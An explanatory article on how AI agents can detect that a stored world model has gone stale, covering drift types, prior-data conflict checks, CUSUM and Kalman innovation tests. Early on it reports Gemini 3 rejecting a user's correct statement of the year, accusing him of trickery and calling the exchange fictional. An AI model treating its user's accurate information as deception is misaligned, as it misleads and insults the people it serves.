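# How an agent can notice that its trusted model of the world is out of date

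## What it means for a trusted model to go stale

Many AI systems act on a stored description of the world. A delivery robot plans its route on a map, a game-playing agent looks ahead with a simulator it learned from experience, and a language model answers questions from what it learned in training. An agent's *reference model* is the stored description of the world that it trusts and acts on, whether it learned the description or someone supplied it. A reference model is *stale* when it was accurate when made but is now wrong because the world has changed.

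Google's language model Gemini 3 gave a small, harmless example in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access to it a day before its release, told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that its replies accused Karpathy of trickery. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, its replies dismissed repeated attempts to prove the date until a Google search confirmed it.

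The training data was sound when Google collected it, but the date had since changed. The *prediction error*, the gap between what the reference model predicted and what the agent then observed, could have revealed this. Gemini's training pointed to 2024 and the conversation pointed to 2025, so the error was there from Karpathy's first attempt. In its replies, Gemini attributed the error to a dishonest user.

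Gemini's reference model was internal because training had spread it across the network's weights, where nobody can look up the entry for the date and correct it. A *world model*, which learns to predict the next state or observation from the current state and an action, is internal in the same way. Other reference models sit outside the agent, in maps, databases and stores of remembered facts. After outages on its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. How much AI contributed to the outages is disputed. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was gone before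 the meeting the document was written for. Unlike network weights, a wiki can be read, dated and corrected by people, but advice inferred from an old page may not show how old the page is.

### Why confidence makes the problem worse

A confident model can outweigh the evidence against it, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose an agent's *prior*, the probability distribution stating what it believes before it sees the new data, gives a 0.999 chance that its model still holds. It then meets a piece of evidence that is twenty times likelier if the world has changed than if it has not. Bayes' rule divides the odds by twenty, from 999 to 1 down to about 50 to 1, and the agent still gives the old model 98%. A second independent piece of the same strength brings that to 71%, and a third to 11%. An agent that starts at 0.999999 needs five such pieces before it favours the change, and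 one that starts at exactly 1 will never get there. (Statisticians speak of *prior-data conflict* when the data point to values that the prior treats as very unlikely.)

All this assumes that the agent takes the evidence at face value. If it thinks that someone is probably feeding it forgeries, a document dated 2025 is almost as likely in an unchanged world as in a changed one. The factor of twenty then shrinks towards one, and more documents do very little to change the agent's belief. Gemini 3 behaved much as this arithmetic predicts, though that doesn't show whether anything inside the network resembles Bayes' rule. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who used the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, quotes the model's summarised reasoning: "I must treat this as a purely fictional scenario".

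A model can also stay out of date because it determines where the agent goes, and therefore what it observes. The standard illustration is a maze in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent plans with a table that records, for each square and each move, the square and the reward that followed when it last tried that move. At first the only way to the goal is around the left end of a barrier, and the agent learns it. After 3,000 steps a shorter way opens on the right, and the old way stays open. An agent that plans with its table keeps going left and collecting its reward, and its prediction error is zero even though its model is wrong. More planning with the old table makes the agent even less likely to step right. Occasional random moves hardly help, because the agent would need a long run of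 them in the correct direction.

When the change blocks the agent's usual path instead, following the plan runs the agent into the barrier and exposes the error, though the agent may wander for a while before it finds another way. So a model that overestimates what the agent can achieve tends to get corrected, but one that underestimates it may not. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tests both cases in mazes. One version of the agent counts the time steps *n* since it last tried each move and adds a bonus proportional to √*n* to that move's value, so that long-neglected moves slowly become attractive. This wastes some moves when nothing has changed.

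A trusted model can also go stale within a single task, when it may be only minutes old. A June article in Fortune (2026) on AI agents that issue commands to computer systems described how an agent that reasons for a long time without checking its environment forms assumptions that drift from the system's real state, and then acts on them.

### Noise, broken sensors and models that were never right

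Prediction errors have other causes, and from inside the agent some of them look very much like staleness.

Ordinary noise does not make a model stale. A range sensor's readings scatter around the true distance, so even an accurate map will keep producing small errors. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count such one-off deviations as *concept drift*, the machine-learning term for a change over time in the distribution that the data come from. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, point out that a detector can distinguish drift from noise only if the new pattern remains stable for some time, so the agent has to wait before it can tell. Between the two is what Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call a blip, a short run of observations from a condition that really is different,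 such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday. An agent that rebuilds its model around a blip and then fails to restore the old one ends up worse off than if it had ignored the blip.

A persistent mismatch between a model and an agent's observations can come from a broken sensor as well as from a change in the world. If a robot's camera slips in its mount, every later observation conflicts with the map, even though the map is still correct. The usual formal definition of drift doesn't distinguish these cases. Under that definition, drift occurs between times *t* and *u* whenever P<sub>t</sub>(X, Y) ≠ P<sub>u</sub>(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the label to be predicted. A slipped camera can meet this condition just as a moved wall can, and Webb and colleagues use the replacement of a faulty sensor node as an example of drift. That may be reasonable for a program that only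 has to classify whatever arrives, but an agent harms itself if it rewrites a correct map to match a faulty camera.

A model can also be wrong from the start. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives three reasons why a model may be incorrect: the agent saw too few samples of a random environment, it generalised badly from the samples it had, or the environment changed and the agent has not yet observed the new behaviour. Only the last of these is staleness. Timing often helps to distinguish them, since an original mistake usually produces errors from the first day. But the errors can also start later, as in Khan and Sadaoui's example of a weather predictor trained on autumn data that begins to receive winter data. The relation between conditions and weather is unchanged, and only the mix of conditions has shifted, which the literature calls *virtual drift* (in *real drift* the relation itself changes).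 The errors start on a particular date, as they would if the relation had changed, but they occur because the predictor was never trained on winter data. The distinction matters for the repair, because the autumn data are still accurate and worth keeping, whereas the data behind a stale model are now misleading. To tell these causes apart, the agent needs more than the error itself, for instance a second sensor.

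### Kinds of change

*Abrupt* change replaces one condition with another at once or nearly so, as in a market crash. *Gradual* change takes longer and happens in at least two ways. The world may pass through a series of intermediate states, as when the climate slowly shifts, or the old and new conditions may alternate, with the new one appearing more and more often. Webb and colleagues model the second kind as a mixture in which the data at time *t* into the transition come from the new condition with probability *f*<sub>t</sub> and from the old one with probability 1 − *f*<sub>t</sub>, where *f* climbs from 0 to 1. While *f* is small, the few observations from the new condition look like outliers, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warns that an observer may easily mistake them for random noise.

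*Recurring* change brings back a condition that the agent has met before. Examples include the seasons and a person who uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. An agent that discards its old model at each change has to relearn each condition when it returns.

*Local* change affects one part of what the model covers and leaves the rest as it was. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Webb and colleagues give the example of a new form of fraud that appears in financial records while the older forms continue as before. Local change is hard to detect because most detectors track an average. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases, and a change then makes it wrong on every case in a subgroup that supplies 1% of them. The overall error rate rises to just under 6%, which is easy to put down to chance, but anyone who relies on the model for that subgroup gets only wrong answers. *A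 Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set built around this weakness. The same problem arises with a robot's map, where one blocked corridor in a large building barely changes the average.

### Delay, false alarms and missed changes

A *detector* is a rule for raising an alarm based on the observations. The *changepoint* is the moment when the process producing the data changes. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing relevant has changed. *Detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm that reports it.

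A *missed change* can only be defined relative to a deadline, because many detectors will eventually raise an alarm if they run long enough. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) credits an alarm only if it comes within the first ξ observations after the change, where the designer chooses ξ, and counts anything else as a miss for that change. All alarms within this window are equally good. This criterion suits a robot that has to learn that a bridge is out before driving onto it, as well as changes that end by themselves, where a late alarm would come after the change is over.

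No detector can minimize false alarms, delay and misses all at once. Making a detector more sensitive reduces delay and misses but causes more false alarms, and a threshold usually sets the balance. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a worked example with readings that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. At step 500 the average moves to 0.1, a shift too small to see by eye. A running score rises when recent readings fit the new average better than the old one, and the detector fires when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it fires 60 steps after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make it react much sooner, but on the same readings it then fires at step 112, almost 400 steps before the change.

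A cleverer score cannot remove this conflict. Xie and colleagues state the limit: if α is the rate of false alarms that the designer will tolerate, then as α becomes small the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about

|log α| / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the readings after the change are from those before it. If the average moves by one full standard deviation, D is 0.5. One false alarm per thousand readings then costs a delay of roughly 14 readings, and one per million costs about 28. That is a fairly cheap bargain. Small changes are where it gets expensive, because a shift a tenth as large makes D a hundred times smaller and, in the same limit, the delay a hundred times longer.

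Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, bring misses into the same account. They consider a run of T steps, a probability δ<sub>F</sub> of any false alarm during the run, and a probability δ<sub>D</sub> that the delay reaches or exceeds some length ℓ. For long runs, every detector must satisfy approximately

ℓ ≥ (1/K) [log T + log(1/δ<sub>F</sub>) + log(1 − δ<sub>F</sub> − δ<sub>D</sub>)]

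where K, like D, grows with the difference between the readings before and after the change. Read ℓ as the useful window. A designer who demands fewer false alarms raises the right-hand side, and must then either allow a longer window or accept a larger δ<sub>D</sub>, which means more missed changes. Even the delay alone has no single best answer. Once the designer has fixed the average time to a false alarm, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no procedure gives the shortest expected delay for every possible changepoint, so somebody has to choose which changepoints to protect.

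Better evidence eases all three at once because it makes D and K larger. The agent in the maze that never steps to the right makes the same observations before and after the shortcut opens, so D is zero, and no threshold will help until the agent looks there.

After an alarm goes off, the agent has to decide how to respond. It can *discount* the reference model by giving it less weight, *defer* by handing the decision to a person or another system, or *halt* by stopping the task and moving to a state chosen in advance as safe.

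## Testing a stored belief against new data

To weigh "my model still holds" against "the world has changed", an agent needs to know how likely its observations would be in a changed world. It rarely knows this, because the world can change in so many ways. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) describes a check, first published in 1980, that requires only the agent's stored belief and an assumption about how observations arise, without a rival hypothesis.

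### What the posterior leaves out

Suppose that a robot's map gives the position of a wall, and let θ be the wall's true displacement from that position, in centimetres. The prior p(θ) covers the possible displacements before the robot looks. The *data model* p(y | θ), which statisticians also call the sampling model, gives the probability of each possible sensor reading y for each true value of θ. Once the robot has a reading, the same expression, taken as a function of θ, is the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the updated belief:

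p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / m(y)

The denominator comes from the *prior predictive distribution*, which describes the readings to expect if both the prior and the data model are right. It averages the data model over the prior:

m(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

An agent can simulate this distribution by drawing a displacement from the prior, then a reading from the data model for that displacement, and repeating both steps many times.

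Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sensor returns a single reading of 10, with an error whose standard deviation is also 1. The posterior is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.71. Its mean is five standard deviations from both the mapped position and the reading, so it would be nearly impossible according to either the map or the sensor alone. The posterior's standard deviation does not reflect this conflict, since it would still be 0.71 if the reading had been 0. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes the same insensitivity to conflict in the family of standard models whose posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior.

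The prior predictive distribution does show that the reading of 10 conflicts with the stored belief. A reading is the true displacement plus the sensor's error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The reading of 10 is therefore 7.1 predictive standard deviations from 0.

Box explains the difference by separating two jobs, estimation and criticism. The prior and the data model together form one joint distribution, which splits exactly into the posterior and m(y). The posterior serves for estimating θ on the assumption that the model is adequate, and it contains no information about whether that assumption holds. The information is in m(y), which Bayes' rule divides out. Box's check puts it to use by computing a tail probability:

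P( m(Y) ≤ m(y<sub>obs</sub>) )

Here y<sub>obs</sub> is the actual reading and Y is a random draw from the prior predictive distribution. The result is the prior probability of a reading no more likely than the one observed. For the reading of 10, it is about 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building and checking priors, also converts such probabilities into bits, the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. The reading of 10 scores 39 bits.

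Theimer (2022), in *Bayesian Model Checking*, a guide for people who test equipment for the US Department of Homeland Security, applies the check to old knowledge that no longer describes the system. In the example, the system has to work more than 90% of the time. The prior is overconfident, with the weight of 100 earlier trials and 99 successes, and a new test gives 68 successes in 80 trials. The system worked only 85% of the time in the new test, yet the posterior still gives a better than 90% chance that it meets the requirement. Box's probability falls below 0.05, so the analyst should not rely on the prior. It also falls below 0.05 when 76 of the 80 trials succeed, because 95% is still well short of the prior's 99%. In that case the system probably does meet the requirement, so a conflict with the prior need not mean that the decision is wrong.

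### Reducing the data to what bears on the belief

If a robot takes a hundred readings, Box's form compares all hundred with its predictions. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, compare only a *minimal sufficient statistic* with its prior predictive distribution. A statistic is any summary computed from the data. It is sufficient if, under the data model, it keeps all the information in the data about θ, and minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. For independent normal readings with a known error, the average is such a statistic, because the individual readings add no information about where the wall is once the average is known. For a series of successes and failures, it is the number of successes.

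Evans and Moshonov prove that, given the value of this statistic, the distribution of the remaining detail does not depend on the prior. That detail therefore cannot reveal anything wrong with the prior. If the prior has mean θ<sub>0</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>0</sub>, and n readings with standard deviation 1 have the average ȳ, their tail probability is

2 [1 − Φ( |ȳ − θ<sub>0</sub>| / √(σ<sub>0</sub>² + 1/n) )]

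where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The 1/n matters most when the stored belief is precise. If the map's prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the robot takes one reading of 1, the predictive standard deviation is √(0.01 + 1), almost exactly 1, so sensor noise alone could easily have produced the reading. But if a hundred readings average 1, the predictive standard deviation of that average is √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14. The average then lies 7.1 standard deviations from 0, as far out as the reading of 10 in the first example. The table shows the results for an average of 1 as readings accumulate, assuming they scatter around that average exactly as much as the data model implies.

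| Readings averaging 1 | Posterior mean | Distance from 0 in predictive standard deviations | Tail probability of Evans and Moshonov | Tail probability of Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 10.0 | below 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.24 |

The last column falls and then rises, although the evidence against the map only grows. Evans and Jang (2011) explain why in *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict*. For normally distributed readings, Box's probability depends on the sum of two terms. The first is the squared scatter of the readings around their average, and its chance variation grows without limit as readings accumulate. The second reflects the distance between that average and the prior, and it levels off. With 10,000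 readings, the scatter term has a standard deviation of about 141, while the conflict between the average and the prior contributes 99. In the limit, if the data model is right, Box's probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the prior.

Because the sum includes the scatter of the readings, Box's form also reacts to faults in the data model. Suppose the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1.5, but the data model assumes 1. A hundred readings that average exactly 0 then agree perfectly with the map, but their scatter alone pushes Box's probability below one in a billion. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, accept that the overall check does not show what is wrong, and recommend separate checks for particular faults.

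### What the check measures

Evans and Jang also prove what the 2006 version of the check measures when data are plentiful. Under mild conditions, its tail probability converges to

Π( π(θ) ≤ π(θ<sub>true</sub>) )

where π is the prior density and Π the probability under the prior. This is the prior probability of all the values that the prior rates no likelier than the true one. For a normal prior it equals 2 [1 − Φ( |θ<sub>true</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>| / σ<sub>0</sub> )], which is why the distances in the table approach 10, the true displacement divided by the prior's standard deviation.

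The check measures how far into the tails of the old belief the truth lies, relative to the width of that belief, not the size of the error in centimetres or the harm it could cause. A wall that has moved by 1 cm is ten standard deviations out on a map with a standard deviation of 1 mm, but only a tenth of one on a map with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the map's stated uncertainty is too small, the robot gets alarms about trivial differences, and if it is too large, the robot may hit the wall without the check detecting a conflict. Evans and Moshonov point out that a prior spread evenly over all possible success rates can never conflict with a count of successes.

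### Why the data model comes first

A prior is at fault only if some other value of θ would explain the data well. Suppose the hundred readings averaging 1 are fifty near −9 and fifty near 11. The check on the average still gives 7.1, but no single wall position would produce these readings. If the robot moved the wall on its map to match the average, it would record a position that the sensor never reported.

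Evans and Moshonov therefore test the data model first, and consider it pointless to look for prior-data conflict once the data model has failed. The two faults also differ in their remedy. Enough data will overcome a bad prior, but no amount of data will repair a data model that cannot fit. (They add a caution for large samples, which can expose departures from the data model that are too small to matter.)

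For normally distributed data, Bailey and Box set out the order of the checks. The analyst starts with the residuals, the differences between each reading and the average, in units of the sample's standard deviation. Their distribution does not depend on the true mean and variance, so the prior does not affect it. If the residuals look sound, the analyst compares the sample's variance with the prior, and then the sample's average. Inferences from the posterior make sense only after these checks. Their worked example takes a prior and ten observations from a textbook, and finds no conflict in either the average or the variance. They could not check the residuals, because the textbook reports only the minimal sufficient statistics. Similarly, an agent that stores running averages to save memory can test its prior but not its data model, because it has discarded the detail that test needs.

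### When the data outweigh the prior

The first and last rows of the table show that the strength of the detected conflict may not match the harm the old belief does to the answer. With one reading, the posterior mean is 0.01, almost a full centimetre below the true value, yet the check detects no conflict. With 10,000 readings, the check detects an extreme conflict, but the posterior mean is 0.99 and the old belief hardly affects the answer. To decide whether a conflict can be ignored, Evans and Moshonov compare the posterior with one from a prior that carries no information. If the two answers differ by less than δ, the smallest difference that matters in practice, the analyst can keep the prior.

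One of their examples can be adapted to a robot that has stored how often it finds a door locked. Its prior is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 20, roughly equivalent to 25 earlier visits with the door locked on five of them. On ten new visits, the door is locked nine times. The tail probability is 0.000117, which indicates a clear conflict between the prior and the new data. The conflict matters a great deal because, after these visits, the most likely locking rate is 0.39 with the stored prior and 0.9 with a flat prior. Their formula limits the gap between the two estimates to 23/(23 + n) after n visits, whatever the results, so the robot needs 437 visits to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

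The robot would be wrong about the door for that long, and the method also assumes that the door's new pattern stays the same while the robot counts. Evans and Moshonov find collecting more data the easiest remedy to justify for a statistician estimating a fixed quantity, but an agent in a changing world may not have time to collect it.

A harmless conflict can still be worth knowing about. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, argue that it may reveal a defect in how someone arrived at the prior, even if the data have made up for that defect. Their example is a prior built on misreported results from an earlier experiment. Likewise, one clearly wrong entry on a map might be a reason to recheck others of the same age. Conflict also undermines the common reassurance that small changes to the prior would make little difference. Al-Labadi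 and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, show that this holds for a certain class of inferences when prior and data agree but may fail when they conflict.

### How far belief moved

One weakness of Evans and Moshonov's tail probability is that it can change when the agent records the same information on another scale, a problem that Evans and Jang take up in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012). Suppose the predictive distribution for the logarithm of some quantity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent observes a logarithm of −2. The tail probability is 0.046. If the agent stores the quantity itself instead of its logarithm, the same observation gives 0.52. This change of scale alters which values have low density, and therefore which count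 as surprising.

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, avoid this by measuring how far the data moved the agent's belief. Their simplest measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

KL(y) = ∫ p(θ | y) log [ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ] dθ

The divergence between the prior and the posterior is zero if the data leave the belief unchanged. A large divergence is not necessarily suspicious, because good data should move a vague prior a long way. The check therefore computes P( KL(Y) ≥ KL(y<sub>obs</sub>) ), the probability that data drawn from the prior predictive distribution would produce a divergence at least as large as the observed one. In the first example, the reading of 10 gives a divergence of 12.6, while the average expected under the prior is 0.35.

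For normal readings with a known error, this check gives exactly the same tail probability as Evans and Moshonov's check, though the two can differ in other cases. The divergence depends on the data only through the posterior, so features of the data that do not bear on θ do not affect it, and nobody has to identify a minimal sufficient statistic. This helps with complicated models, where such a statistic may be hard to find. The drawback is that an agent has to compute a posterior for each of many simulated data sets. Nott and colleagues suggest fast approximations where exact posteriors would take too long.

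### A conflict between two models

In *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that "the data by themselves don't conflict with the prior", because they bear on the question only through a model of how they arose. His example is the rise in reading scores in Mississippi after a change in education policy, where either model could be wrong. The case for a sceptical prior is that dramatic gains elsewhere later proved to be artefacts, which is relevant only if Mississippi's policy is comparable to those cases. The favourable evidence depends on treating the state's test scores as unbiased measurements, which they might not be if schools held more weak pupils back a year.

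Gelman uses the same numbers as the first example above, a prior centred on 0 and a reading of 10, and concludes that something is wrong with the prior, the data model or both. Giving either heavier tails would change the resulting estimate. A commenter on *A counterintuitive example where a strong prior pulls an estimate* (2026), a post on his blog, complains of the same imbalance, in which people treat the prior as subjective but don't question the data model.

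Evans and Moshonov can answer that their definition of a conflict already includes the data model. They say a conflict exists when the prior puts most of its probability on values for which the data would be surprising under the data model, and they look for one only after that model has passed its own tests. On this reading, testing the data model first addresses the substance of Gelman's objection, leaving only his objection to the label.

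The reply works for faults that show in the residuals, such as excess scatter or readings in two clusters. It fails for a constant bias, which a slipped camera can cause, because the residuals look normal and the data model passes. The bias then appears as a conflict with the map, just as a moved wall would. A single reading, as in the first example, leaves no residuals to inspect. Gelman's point is therefore strongest in the case that matters most to an agent, where the check can show that the map and the sensor disagree but not which of them is wrong.

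Gelman would use a *posterior predictive check*, which compares the data with predictions from the posterior. It does flag his example, where the reading lies 4.1 standard deviations from what the posterior predicts. But it uses the same data twice, to form the predictions and then to test them. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes such checks as conservative, meaning that they flag too few problems. They also test the updated belief rather than the stored one. With the 10,000 readings in the table, the posterior has moved close to the data, and the average lies only 0.7 standard deviations from its prediction. The updated belief is fine, so the check finds no problem even though the stored belief was badly wrong.

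### Using the check over time

None of these checks uses the order of the readings. The average of a hundred readings is the same in any order, and the theorem that makes it a sufficient statistic depends on θ staying fixed throughout. Suppose a robot with the precise map takes 900 readings that average 0, the wall then moves, and the next 100 readings average 1. The overall average is 0.1, which is less than one predictive standard deviation from the map, so the check does not detect the move. The average of the last 100 readings alone would have been 7.1 predictive standard deviations away. A change during data collection is a failure of the data model, which assumed one fixed position. The check for prior-data conflict suits a change that was complete before the first new reading, so somebody has to decide which reading to count as the first.

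The test can also miss changes when the data are well chosen. Nott and colleagues calculate how often a threshold of 0.05 would detect a prior centred in the wrong place. If the true values come from a distribution that has shifted by two of the prior's standard deviations, with its width unchanged, their formula gives a 29% chance of detection from one reading as uncertain as the prior, and 48% from ten. Further readings of the same object barely help, because the shifted distribution overlaps the old one and some true values still lie in the range the prior predicts. *bayprior* warns that such checks usually lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no decision and treats the tail probability as a continuous measure of surprise, but an agent choosing whether to keep driving still needs a yes-or-no decision.

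A threshold also produces false alarms at a known rate. When the prior and the data model are both right and the data are continuous, the tail probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm in one check out of twenty on average. That rate may be acceptable for a single analysis, but false alarms accumulate if the robot updates its belief after each batch of readings and tests the next batch against the result. In the normal example these tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds one half by the fourteenth check and 99% by the hundredth. Even with a threshold of 0.001, checking every minute gives a false alarm about every 17 hours on average for each wall on the map.

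## Tests that run continuously on prediction errors

A test built to run continuously takes prediction errors in order and carries evidence forward from each one to the next. It drops old evidence that would hide a recent change if all the readings were pooled. False alarms accumulate when a one-off check is repeated, so the test's designer counts them over the whole run instead of per check.

### Adding up errors with CUSUM

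The statistician E. S. Page published the classic test of this kind in 1954. Its name, CUSUM, is short for cumulative sum, and factories use it to notice when the average of some measured quality has moved. To apply it, an agent needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its prediction errors from a period when its reference model was accurate. It standardises each new error e<sub>t</sub>:

z<sub>t</sub> = (e<sub>t</sub> − μ) / σ

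It then subtracts a slack k, adds the result to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it would otherwise be negative:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the agent raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, standardised errors of 0.3, 1.2, −0.9, 2.1 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0.7, 0, 1.6 and 2.7.

While the model is accurate, z averages 0 and the slack pulls the sum down by k per step. If the mean error rises by δ standard deviations, the average pull becomes δ − k, so the sum tends to rise only when δ exceeds k. For normal errors, k = δ/2 is the natural choice for detecting a shift of δ, because z − δ/2 is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the error's likelihood after the shift and its likelihood before. A slack of 0.5 therefore suits shifts of one standard deviation.

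Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation from Siegmund (1985) for the average number of steps to an alarm:

(e<sup>−2Δb</sup> + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166. When Δ is zero, the result is b². The formula gives the following values for k = 0.5 and h = 8, with independent normal errors.

| Shift in the mean error, in standard deviations | Average steps to an alarm |
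|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 19,112 |
| 0.25 | 738 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 1 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 | 8.7 |

The approximation is good enough for this purpose, since at h = 6 it gives 2,573 steps between false alarms and the exact figure is 2,553. The delays assume the sum is at zero when the change comes. It is often a little higher, so actual delays tend to be slightly shorter. An agent that also watches for downward shifts runs a second sum on −z, which halves the time between false alarms to about 9,600 steps.

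At one prediction per second, 19,112 steps is a little over five hours. A threshold on single errors with the same false-alarm rate would be 3.88 standard deviations and take about 500 steps to catch a shift of 1. CUSUM catches this shift much sooner because it adds up errors that are individually unremarkable. For a shift of 4, the single-error threshold is slightly faster, taking under two steps while CUSUM takes nearly three.

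The reset also keeps the 900 accurate readings taken before the wall moved from delaying detection. The move shifted the readings by one standard deviation, so CUSUM would catch it after about 16 new readings. If a shift is smaller than the slack k, such as 0.25 standard deviations, the sum still drifts downwards on average, and CUSUM raises an alarm only when large errors happen to cluster. A smaller k would help, but h would have to be higher to keep false alarms as rare as before.

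These figures depend heavily on the assumptions about the period before the change. If the agent's σ is a sixth too small, so that the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the time between false alarms falls from 19,000 steps to about 1,950.

Correlation between successive errors is a bigger problem. A robot that misjudges its speed on a wet floor will probably misjudge it at the next step too, so large errors arrive in runs, which CUSUM is designed to react to. For a related test on recorded data, *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that the variance of the sums is inflated by a factor of about 1 + 2(ρ<sub>1</sub> + ρ<sub>2</sub> + …), where ρ<sub>h</sub> is the correlation between errors h steps apart.

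If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, their long-run variance is 3 times what it would be if they were independent. Putting that variance into Siegmund's formula is only a rough correction, but it cuts the estimated time between false alarms from 19,000 steps to about 140.

*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) measures how correlation between successive readings affects a detector that sums readings over a moving window. In simulations with a hundred sensors and a change at step 5,000, the average number of false positives was 0.3 with independent noise, but rose to 63, 499 and 4,219 at correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the threshold brought the false positives back down, but at a correlation of 0.5 the detector then took an average of 4,664 steps, out of a possible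 5,000, to react to a shift of 0.5. For strongly correlated data, the paper recommends first fitting a model of the correlation, then monitoring what that model leaves unexplained.

### The innovation test on a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as a robot's position, by predicting the next measurement and correcting its estimate when the measurement arrives. Engineers call the prediction error the *innovation*, ν. The filter also computes the covariance matrix V that the innovation should have, so no separate baseline is needed to standardise it. The test statistic is the *normalised innovation squared*:

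ε = ν<sup>T</sup> V<sup>−1</sup> ν

If the filter's assumptions hold, ε follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of quantities measured at each step. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal variables, and its mean is m. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that computing ε does not require the true state, which a working robot rarely knows.

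For a position sensor with m = 2 and independent errors in the two directions, an innovation two standard deviations out in each direction scores 4 + 4 = 8. The threshold for one false alarm per thousand readings is 13.8, so the filter accepts the reading. A sensor with a constant bias of one standard deviation in each direction would pass this test more than 98% of the time.

Averaging makes such a bias visible. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages the statistic over a window of K steps, whose sum has Km degrees of freedom. With K = 50 in the example, an alarm threshold of 2.99 on the average gives one false alarm per thousand windows when the expected value is 2. The constant bias raises the expected value to 4, so nearly every full window collected after the change would trigger an alarm. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose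 Estimation* (2021) interprets a high average as a sign of overconfidence or bias, and a low one as a sign that the filter overstates its uncertainty.

The test assumes that, before the change, the filter had the right motion and measurement models and the right noise levels. Under those assumptions the innovations are also independent, so correlation among them is a symptom of a faulty filter. Correlation doesn't change how often a single reading crosses the threshold, but it makes those alarms cluster. It also affects the windowed average, so with a correlation of 0.5 between successive innovations, the 50-step test in the example would give roughly eight times as many false alarms.

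Many filters also discard readings with a large ε as outliers, which is called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual chi-squared comparison is invalid for the readings that remain. If a gate removes the most extreme 5% of readings in the two-dimensional example, the rest average 1.68 even when the filter is perfect. An average of 2 among the accepted readings would therefore look normal but may indicate a problem with the filter.

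### Estimating how long current conditions have lasted

CUSUM detects that something changed but indicates only roughly when. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) compute a probability for every possible *run length*, r<sub>t</sub>, which is the time since the last changepoint. One of their motivating examples is a robot whose map shows an open door that someone has since closed. At each step, the current run ends with probability H, the *hazard*, or otherwise grows by one. If changes are equally likely at every step and occur every 250 steps on average, H is 1/250.

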